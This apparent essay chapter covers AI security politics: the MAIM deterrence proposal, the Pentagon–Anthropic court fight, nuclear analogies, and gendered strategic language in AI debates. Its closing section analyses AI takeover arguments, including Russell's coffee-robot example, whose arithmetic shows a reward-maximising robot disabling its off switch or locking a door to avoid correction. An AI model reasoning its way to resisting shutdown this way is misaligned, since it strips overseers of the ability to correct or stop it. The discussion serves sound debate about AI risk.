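*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), appeals to both kinds of security. It proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, under which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. The paper models MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

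Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that said America "must win", and Alexandr Wang had paid for the advertisement about winning the AI war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of extinction and promotes the strategy as a way both to "ensure U.S. leadership" and to "guarantee a beneficial global future".

The proposal treats a rival's superintelligence as a threat to the nation and an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat to every nation, and it justifies the same sabotage on both grounds. This is a partial counterexample to Sears's argument, because states restrain one another out of national self-interest. But they do so through threats, which work only if each state can tell what the others are building.

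During the Cold War, each side promised to respond to a nuclear attack, an event that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, based on a guess about how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that two of every 100 large training runs are real bids for dominance, and that intelligence services correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary runs. For every 100 runs, they would raise an average of 11.6 alarms, of which 1.8 would be correct. A state that acted on every alarm would attack an ordinary commercial project more than five times out of six.

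AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that states will have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage anyway, since a rival with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat their nuclear forces. If so, governments can only choose whether to agree on limits to sabotage. This is a good argument for agreeing on limits early, but it doesn't address false alarms, which only inspections or much better intelligence could reduce.

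### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law to designate an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the military wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) dates the decision to designate it to a social media post of 27 February, five days before it received any formal notice.

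According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The court called the record the government submitted to justify this "slim", and found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

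A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

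The president and the defence secretary were the speakers in this case, the nation was the threatened object, and the contractor ban was plainly an exceptional measure. The courts became part of the audience, and they disagreed. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had already questioned at a hearing in May whether the court could second-guess the secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted the secretary's authority to identify threats more than it confirmed this particular threat, although Katsas called the fear reasonable.

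The fear has some basis. Suppliers can change a model in ways that buyers cannot easily detect, and a company with strong views about how people use its product has a motive to enforce them. This could justify removing Claude from weapons systems, but it is a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write its civilian software.

Sears's distinction fits this case badly. Anthropic's two limits concerned the privacy of Americans and whether a machine may decide to kill someone, and they would not have protected humanity from a superintelligence. The conflict was therefore mostly between the security of the state and limits on its power over individuals.

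The ruling may not last, as Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

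### Burnham's call for human control

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to securing humanity in Sears's sense. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The day before, the heads of the UK AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (reported in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

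The threat Burnham describes is the technology itself, not a rival state. The measures he proposes are fairly ordinary. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which people can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Aviation authorities already expect much of this from airlines. Nothing in the compact would halt a training run. Burnham hopes to sign it at a summit in November 2027, which is late if the tipping point is as close as he says.

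Burnham also announced national security measures on the same day, including a review of every department's cyber defences. The review followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently using AI tools. Protecting the nation did not conflict with protecting humanity here, because better cyber defences for the British government make nobody else less safe. The conflict that Sears describes is sharper when a country's security depends on having a more powerful model than its rivals.

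Britain cannot secure humanity by itself, since American and Chinese companies lead the field. Trump rejected limits on superintelligence hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the UN in September, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Trump also posted that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham's statement is so far a securitising move at most, because the American government, the most important part of its audience, has not accepted it.

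### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Advocates of a national AI project and people who warn that AI could cause human extinction both compare AI with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner likens his peers to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, physicists who helped develop the atomic bomb. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, which governments track to keep it out of the wrong hands. People can use the comparison to argue for a new Manhattan Project or for a new non-proliferation treaty. Which of these it supports depends on which features AI and nuclear weapons share.

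Nuclear weapons and frontier AI models differ in who owns them. Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret and have owned them ever since. Private companies build frontier models and sell access to them, as the defence analyst Iskander Rehman points out in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. No warhead supplier ever restricted which wars the Pentagon could use its warheads in. In an emergency, governments can take over private technology or compel companies to help. Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 could let a president compel AI companies to support the military.

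Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than superintelligence would be. When the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected the radioactive debris on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence and thinks people may recognise it only gradually. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and many thousands of chips, but satellite photographs do not show whether the computers are training a superintelligence or doing ordinary work such as recommending films.

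The comparison with uranium works for chips, which are physical, scarce and hard to make, but not for finished models, which are easy to copy. Someone who steals a model can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, and companies publish some models for anyone to download. Controls on chips can therefore slow the training of new systems but do little about those that have already spread. AI's effects may spread more slowly than the bomb's did. Hiroshima changed world politics within days, but widely useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to alter an economy, according to evidence Rehman cites.

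Rehman writes that nuclear security means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Cold War planners feared that a doomsday device might go off by accident, but nobody expected it to deceive its guards, because a warhead has no goals. This difference undermines the analogy with deterrence more than any other. A secure nuclear arsenal makes a country safer from attack, but a country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control has endangered itself before any rival responds. A well-informed government therefore has a reason for restraint that no nuclear power had, provided that it believes loss of control is likely enough.

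By the end of 1945 people knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. No comparable event has shown what losing control of AI would do. Knowledge of nuclear weapons' effects was still incomplete in 1945, since scientists worked out only in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities might cause a "nuclear winter". But physicists could calculate the size of an explosion in advance, while nobody has equations for the chance of an AI takeover.

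Treating AI as a weapon exaggerates how easily governments can own, monitor and restrict it, and understates the danger to the country that builds it. The comparison is most useful for specific problems, such as tracking scarce materials or agreeing on inspections between countries that distrust each other.

### Whether race and extinction talk weakens safety standards

Critics of military AI also draw on nuclear history, but they look to power stations rather than bombs. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of extinction to replace established safety standards with weaker ones.

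Their example of a better approach is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated the technical question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk people will accept. Experts should answer the first, and in a democracy the public and its representatives should answer the second. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in daily life. He suggested a design target of about one death a year per 100 million people.

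Engineers then have to show that a system meets the agreed limit by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The strictest level on one common scale allows a safety system to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI laboratories use the term without the rigor it requires. Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other laboratories promised that their models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a number. A military officer who sees the term "safety case" may assume that a model has passed tests that nobody has run.

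They also accuse companies and militaries of testing general abilities, such as solving puzzles, and treating the scores as evidence that a model is fit for war. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. In Gaza, they report, an Israeli algorithm counted the mobile phones in an area to estimate how many civilians an attack there might harm, so it missed people whose phones had run out of power and children who had no phones. An ordinary check of whether the method suited its purpose would have caught this mistake, which has nothing to do with superintelligence.

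The complaint about terminology is convincing, and so is the demand that someone other than the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The claim that talk about extinction led officials to relax military standards is much weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West quote companies that invoke the race with China, but they do not identify a military standard that officials relaxed because of such talk. Their clearest example of contempt for safety is JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. Vance was dismissing warnings about AI, so it is hard to blame his remark on the people who give those warnings.

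Extinction talk, unlike race talk, is also a reason for stricter standards. If a system might kill everyone, under Starr's method it would need far more testing. A 1% chance of extinction in a given year would expose each person to a risk 100 times Starr's upper limit. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was a chance of no more than three in a million. As a risk to each person, that is about 33 times lower than Starr's upper limit.

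Still, Compton's limit supports one part of the criticism. A physicist chose it during a secret wartime project, and the public whose lives were at stake had no say. He could apply it only because his colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. A company that adopted the same limit for AI could not show that its systems met it. If the British institute is right that no known method ensures that models behave as intended, no developer can yet write an honest safety case showing that it would keep control of a much more capable system.

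The paper's account of the Cold War is too favorable. Starr's limits were for civilian reactors, and while engineers were developing those reactors, the American government was exploding bombs in the open air in Nevada and fallout was reaching people downwind. Some of the paper's claims about AI have also aged poorly. It describes AI as a support function and "not a weapon itself", but that distinction is hard to maintain for a drone that picks its own target or software that breaks into a government department. Its claim that models cannot solve tasks outside their training data is no longer true of the leading systems. The case for testing each military use separately still holds despite these problems, because even a more capable model can be wrong about who is in a building.

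Control over AI has changed less than the technology itself. In 2025, AI companies mostly set their own limits. The American government now also reviews the most capable models, but its framework is secret, so voters still cannot find out how much risk it has accepted on their behalf.

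## Gender in the language of strategy

JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" made worrying about AI sound feeble without arguing that any particular danger was small. Carol Cohn has argued since the 1980s that national security experts dismiss some concerns this way, treating them as soft or unmanly before anyone has weighed them. Her evidence comes from people who planned for nuclear war, so applying it to AI requires further argument.

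### A year among nuclear strategists

Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes a 1984 summer workshop on nuclear weapons, where she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks and supplied the theory behind American nuclear strategy. For two weeks she listened to them discuss nuclear war without any sign of horror, and wondered how they could think that way. The university's centre for defence technology and arms control then offered her a place, and she stayed for a year, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training.

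Cohn liked many of the men she studied and found them funny, clever and decent. In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of the study, she explained that she wanted to know how "sane men of goodwill" could reach conclusions that looked irrational and immoral. She also treated herself as a subject, because her thinking changed as she learned to talk like her colleagues. She called their vocabulary "technostrategic" because it came from mathematical modelling, game theory and systems analysis as much as from politics.

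### What Cohn recorded

Much of the vocabulary was euphemism. A "clean bomb" releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" destroys cities, and the people killed are called "collateral damage". Analysts spoke of "surgically clean" strikes on Soviet missiles and command centres, though official estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

The lecturers used sexual imagery openly, though Cohn had expected to have to eavesdrop to hear it. They discussed "deep penetration", and one professor explained that the new MX missile would go into existing silos because "they're in the nicest hole". A military adviser to the National Security Council described firing most of the arsenal in "one orgasmic whump". Cohn warned against inferring the speakers' motives from these images, which they had taken from the wider culture, and she found the popular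 theory of "missile envy" too simple. She asked instead how the images made the work easier. When an officer on a nuclear submarine invited visitors to "pat the missile", she saw patting as a gesture of sexual possession, but also as something people do to babies and dogs, which makes the missile seem harmless.

Other images came from home and family life. Submarine crews called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". Warheads were "reentry vehicles", or RVs, the same abbreviation used for family camper vans. The annual plan for producing weapons was "the shopping list". Other terms described weapons as if they were people. "Fratricide" meant one warhead destroying another from its own side, and "survivability" referred to missiles rather than people.

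The bomb's makers also used the language of birth. At Los Alamos the atomic bomb was called "Oppenheimer's baby", and before the first tests scientists said they hoped for a boy (a bomb that worked) and not a girl (a dud). Edward Teller announced the successful hydrogen bomb test of 1952 with the telegram "It's a boy". People who wanted to belittle Teller called him the hydrogen bomb's mother, saying he had only carried Stanislaw Ulam's idea. Decades later, an officer at US Space Command told Cohn's group that the command would play "the motherhood role" for a new satellite system, meaning it would maintain the system.

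Cohn suggests that men were claiming women's power to create life. A simpler explanation is that people often call a project their baby, but that does not explain why a dud was called a girl or why the lesser contributor was called the mother. In both cases the speakers ranked male above female, so these examples are better evidence about gender than the jokes about missiles.

### Questions that had no place

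Cohn found the language fun. The acronyms were quick and racy, and using them made her feel like an insider with some control over the weapons. The more fluent she became, the less nuclear war frightened her. At first she asked questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance", they talked to her at length.

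She then found that she could no longer express what she cared about. The vocabulary had no word for peace. The closest term was "strategic stability", a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

Cohn did not think blunter words would solve this, because the theories themselves were about weapons. She quotes a 1985 article about a world in which every missile carries one warhead and it takes about two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. An attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. By this count, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed", although 1,000 nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country.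 If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five, and the side that struck first could end up with more missiles than its victim.

The arithmetic has a narrower use in giving both sides a reason to ban missiles with many warheads, which could make war less likely. But "worse off" wrongly describes the two countries, and someone who had stopped thinking about the people in them could easily miss that.

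Cohn's strongest claim, that it was "physically impossible" to voice her concerns in this language, is an exaggeration, since any analyst could have said that ten million people would die. Her evidence supports the narrower claims that experts who raised such concerns lost credibility, and that she eventually stopped thinking of them without anyone telling her to. The second effect is harder to correct because people who have forgotten a question do not feel silenced.

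### How a concern drops out

In "Wars, Wimps, and Women" (1993), Cohn describes a physicist modelling nuclear attacks with colleagues. When they changed some assumptions, the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. According to Rofer, in *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*, the physicist suddenly noticed the group calling this "only" 30 million deaths. He said so, and the others shamed him. Nobody replied or looked at him, and he told Cohn, "I felt like a woman." Later in the essay, somebody calls Cohn a wimp because her team in a war game has refused to use its nuclear weapons. Her reasons had included strategy and intelligence as well as morality, but she writes that they all "just disappeared".

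Cohn explained the mechanism more fully in a 2019 essay. People associate dispassion, aggression and risk-taking with masculinity, and emotion, empathy and vulnerability with femininity, and they value the masculine traits more. An expert who mentions the suffering of victims therefore seems less fit to judge strategy. Other experts see this and keep quiet, so nobody examines the concern, and newcomers may conclude that it is irrelevant.

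None of this depends on the speaker's sex. The physicist was a man, but one of Cohn's best examples is Nikki Haley, who was the American ambassador to the UN in 2017. Haley said that year that as a mother and a daughter she wanted nothing more than a world without nuclear weapons, and added, "But we have to be realistic." She acknowledged the concern as a family feeling and then set it aside.

It is hard to tell whether the experts were avoiding femininity or only weakness. Many professions discourage people from dwelling on horror at work, and a surgeon who kept mentioning the patient's children might also meet an awkward silence. The physicist's remark and the word "wimp" tie the silence to gender in two separate cases.

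Rofer, who worked as a chemist at Los Alamos for 35 years, argues that American presidents have hidden acts of restraint because opponents could portray them as weak or feminine. John F. Kennedy, for example, helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he kept the agreement secret. Fear of looking weak would explain the secrecy even if gender played no part. Kennedy still made the concession, so a leader may choose an option that he cannot mention in public.

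### How far the nuclear evidence goes

Cohn observed one centre for one year, with some visits to military bases. She did not count how often people used sexual images or compare strategists with another profession that uses words like "penetration" technically, such as oil engineers. An anthropologist, Sharon Traweek, made a similar argument about high-energy physicists. Science Musings (1992) describes how a columnist first called Traweek's reading far-fetched, then partly conceded after colleagues, most of them women, objected. This shows that people familiar with science found the argument plausible, but not how common the language was.

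*The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) gives a second account from inside the field. Larkin first read Cohn in 2016, in a nuclear politics class made up entirely of women, and took the vocabulary as a challenge. Now a nuclear scholar, she has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and then take little part in the discussion, a reaction she blames on her own indoctrination. Her experience closely matches Cohn's, but it is not independent evidence, because reading Cohn had taught her what to look for.

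Larkin judges the strategists less harshly than she did when she was younger. She writes that every field has its own jargon, that some emotional distance is probably necessary, and that the great majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to prevent nuclear war. She also describes nuclear professionals nearly coming to blows over the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear exchange. Experts can therefore raise the subject at least sometimes, which counts against the strongest form of Cohn's claim. Larkin still thinks that terms such as "stability" hide more than they reveal, but she leaves open exactly how the language distorts decisions and whether it makes leaders more willing to use the weapons.

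Abstraction has legitimate uses that are easy to miss in the physicist's story. The difference between 36 million and 30 million deaths is six million people, and only someone willing to compare the totals can take those lives into account. His colleagues were wrong to sound pleased about the lower number, but refusing to count would have been worse.

Women use the same vocabulary. Cohn noticed that women and doves enjoyed it as much as men and hawks did, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names Margaret Thatcher, Madeleine Albright and Condoleezza Rice as women associated with forceful policies. IIP's *Might Feminism Revive Arms Control* cites a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which American women were at least as willing as men to support a nuclear strike on Iran. These examples count against the expectation that having more women in the field will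 by itself make strategy gentler. New America's *The Consensual Straitjacket* (2019) argues more carefully for bringing in women and a wider range of ideas together. Its title is a phrase that Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, used to describe how pressures on women and pressures to conform jointly discourage new thinking. Cohn's explanation is consistent with the examples, since it predicts that anyone who wants to be taken seriously will adopt the language. But if men and women would sound alike even if she were wrong, the similarity cannot confirm her theory.

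The analysis can also repeat the stereotypes it criticises. Repeatedly calling compassion feminine may strengthen the association that supposedly keeps people from voicing it. Cohn can reply that she is reporting other people's associations, but analysts do not always agree on what those are. She lists caution among the traits that people treat as feminine, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Women and nuclear weapons policy* lists prudence among the strengths of the stereotypical male leader. An analyst can therefore use gender to explain either why a government rejected a careful policy or why it adopted one.

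Even a correct analysis of the language would not show that the strategy was wrong. A defender of deterrence replies to Cohn in the Global Security Review that nuclear weapons serve women's interests by preventing the large wars in which soldiers commit mass sexual violence. Only evidence about what causes wars can test that claim. Musgrave notes in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* that Cohn's interest in language is part of a political project to dismantle a patriarchal international order, but this does not refute her.

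### Applying the argument to AI

An argument that the same thing is happening with AI needs four premises:

1. Shared language: people have to master a specialised vocabulary before others take them seriously about AI.
2. Gender: that vocabulary marks concerns such as suffering, dependence and caution as feminine.
3. Silence: people stop raising those concerns because of this association.
4. Effect: decisions about AI differ as a result.

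Five common terms provide a first test.

| Term | Meaning | What is documented | What is only suggestive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | The rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it | Researchers use it as a technical term | Its likeness to the missile imagery |
| p(doom) | A person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe | People state it as a single number | That it numbs people, as nuclear jargon numbed Cohn |
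| Decel | Short for "decelerationist", an insult for someone who wants to slow AI down | Supporters of faster AI use it against critics | Its echo of "incel", a slur for sexually unsuccessful men |
| Godfather | A press nickname for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun | The title is male, though the press also calls Fei-Fei Li the "godmother of AI" | Its likeness to "Oppenheimer's baby" |
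| Winning | Beating a rival country or company | Officials and executives use it constantly | That audiences hear it as masculine |

The premise about shared language holds for some laboratories and research groups, where a newcomer who doesn't know the term "takeoff" will struggle to follow a meeting. It is doubtful for public debate, because politicians, executives and campaigners use different words, and Paul Christiano warned in plain English of AI systems that "call the shots". Cohn wrote that the nuclear vocabulary would have mattered little if it had been one way of speaking among several. By her standard, AI vocabulary should have less power in public debate than technostrategic language had among strategists.

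"Decel" is the best support for the premise about gender because, roughly like "wimp" in the war game, it labels a person instead of answering an argument. If speakers hear "incel" in it, they are also calling caution unmanly, but the resemblance could be accidental, since "decelerationist" would shorten to "decel" anyway. "Hand-wringing" similarly makes concern about safety look like nervousness. Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstract words lean slightly masculine, but this adds little support.

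The title "godfather" fits the theory badly. It is masculine and gives the men who hold it authority, as fatherhood did for the bomb's makers. But Hinton and Bengio use that authority to warn that AI could escape human control, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea. A masculine title can help a speaker be heard on either side of this debate.

"Takeoff" and "p(doom)" can be used to test the premise that strategic language is silent about people. Cohn complained that weapons had become the subject of such language, and her complaint applies to some uses of "takeoff". In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, a definition that doesn't mention people. However, researchers care about the speed largely because it determines how long people would have to react. The metaphor may be more misleading than the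 abstraction, since an aeroplane normally takes off with a pilot in control.

"P(doom)" is almost the opposite of a euphemism. Nuclear strategists described an attack from the viewpoint of those who would launch it, but people who state a p(doom) usually count themselves among the victims. Still, one person may mean extinction by it and another permanent tyranny, and neither meaning covers job loss or a misdiagnosis by a faulty system. These omissions come from how people define doom, and nothing suggests that gender is the reason. Speakers can also lose an audience by using alarming language, as one of the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed did. That is part of the mechanism Cohn described, but the interviewee said nothing about femininity.

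Talk of winning has the closest parallel in nuclear strategy. A strategist who counted surviving missiles could overlook the people underneath them, and an official who measures victory by the gap between American and Chinese test scores can overlook whether either country's models are safe. Cohn also noticed that planners who asked only what the Soviet Union could do soon assumed that it intended to do it. Sam Altman made a similar leap when he talked of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Both errors are well documented, but people could make them in any vocabulary because they concern evidence and measurement.

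The premise that this language affects decisions has the least support, even for nuclear weapons. Cohn suspected that technostrategic language mostly served as a "gloss", a respectable justification for decisions officials had made for other reasons. If that is also true of AI, changing the vocabulary would change few decisions. After years of talk about winning, the American government restricted some of its own companies' models in 2026, so caution was still part of the discussion. However, Trump cited the race when he rejected a slowdown.

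Things may be different in private, where Cohn did her work, and public statements reveal little about what people say there. A researcher could spend a year inside a frontier laboratory or a defence ministry and record each time someone raised a safety concern, how colleagues responded, and whether that person raised it again. If colleagues mocked the concern as soft and nobody raised it again, while people kept raising equally inconvenient concerns about cost or schedule, that would be good evidence for Cohn's mechanism.

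## The claim that fear of AI takeover is a male projection

Some critics of AI warnings say that the fear of an AI takeover is masculine. In their view, people who expect a superintelligent system to seize power are imagining a machine with the ambitions of a competitive man. By contrast, Cohn found that nuclear strategists dismissed caution as feminine.

### Who makes the claim

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argued that it does not determine what the goal is. He attributed despots' ambitions to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in humans. Pinker found it telling that many forecasters never consider that AI might naturally develop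 "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Geoffrey Hinton has since proposed giving AI maternal instincts, though engineers would have to build them in.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then worked on AI at Facebook, made a similar case in their 2019 *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In their view, people easily confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. AI never went through natural selection, they argued, so it never needed a survival instinct. They gave the example of male elephants, which often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They concluded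 that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The journalist Pravina Rudra (2023) wrote *Why are men so scared of robots?* for the New Statesman the day after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had hosted the summit and followed it with a public conversation with Elon Musk. Without appealing to evolution, Rudra attributed such men's fixation on AI to a "desire to play superhero". Sunak collects lightsabers, Musk had a ten-second part in *Iron Man 2*, and a poem on Nick Bostrom's website describes a "tweedy don" who flies off at night in a cape to stop catastrophes. Rudra thinks men want a villain to defeat, whereas Pinker thinks they project their own ambitions onto the machine.

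Another version of the claim is that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around them, so a cleverer machine threatens their identity and they call it a danger to everyone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to catalogue what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. Only one guest made this argument, while five argued that AI is harmless because it lacks evolved drives, and 12 argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate or displace humanity. The counts are approximate because language models did the sorting, and one podcast's guests are a poor sample of AI's critics.

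### The steps of the argument

Put together, these statements make an argument that nobody quoted here sets out in full:

1. The drive to dominate others is a product of natural selection, and in humans it is mostly male.
2. AI systems have no such evolutionary history.
3. So AI will not seek power unless someone builds it to.
4. People who expect it to seek power anyway are describing themselves.

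The elephants are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But the prediction about machines doesn't depend on whether that drive is mostly male, because AI would not have inherited it even if women were exactly as domineering as men. Gender matters only to the explanation of why some people fear AI takeover.

No AI system has competed for a mate, but one could still pick up some of the traits that evolution gave humans. Training is also a kind of selection, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who want power. Nothing guarantees that a system would acquire these traits, however.

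The flaw in the argument is that an AI system could seek power without having a drive to dominate. People cut down the forests where orangutans live because they want the land for palm oil. They have no wish to rule over orangutans, and testosterone explains very little of their behavior. An AI system might similarly take control from people because doing so would help it achieve some other goal.

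### A robot with an errand

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists self-preservation, resources, better cognitive abilities and protection of the agent's existing goals among these means. An agent would pursue them because they help achieve nearly any goal, even if it didn't value them for their own sake.

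When LeCun posted his essay with Zador on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot earns one point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and that there is a 10% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 points. If it can disable the switch without losing any points, it can expect 1 point by doing so, and a robot that maximizes its expected points will.

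The robot would still resist being switched off if the detour lost it 0.05 points, since 0.95 is more than 0.9, but not if it lost 0.2. In general, the robot resists whenever the chance of being switched off is greater than the number of points it would lose by resisting. The calculation is the same whether the robot fetches tea or sorts the post, and it includes no number for fear, pride or a love of power. There are exceptions; for example, a robot that earned its point by being switched off would protect the switch.

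LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. A penalty of 0.5 points for touching the switch would remove the robot's reason to disable it, because the robot could then expect only 0.5 points if it disabled the switch and 0.9 if it did not. But the penalty covers only what the engineers thought of. If the robot can lock the kitchen door without a penalty, it can again expect 1 point. LeCun proposed correcting the objective whenever a fault appears, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell took the same example as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, but correction works only while people can still make corrections, and the robot has a reason to prevent them.

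In Russell's original version, the robot could also switch off the human. Zador thought this showed "our own warped perspective". He argued that humans default to killing, that a robot that tried it would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Zador was probably right that killing is seldom the easiest option, but Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is already a case of loss of control.

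By the end, the argument had largely moved on from testosterone. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, concluded that the main disagreement was over whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they really want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across the podcast. When optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other, about two-thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and 11% concerned values.

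Pinker uses the phrase again in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, where he mocks people for imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers complain that he has overlooked instrumental convergence, which is a little unfair. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he considered an AI that causes a disaster while pursuing a harmless goal. He called the idea "self-refuting" because it requires engineers clever enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

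His point about testing is somewhat persuasive, but a test is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. His point about stupidity conflicts with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could understand what people meant and still have been trained to pursue something else.

### The prediction and the person who makes it

Even if all these diagnoses were correct, they would not show that AI is safe. Rejecting a prediction because of its makers' psychology is the genetic fallacy again. If a man whose house once burned down tells his neighbours that their wiring is dangerous, based only on a feeling, they can ignore him, but his fear is not evidence that their wiring is safe.

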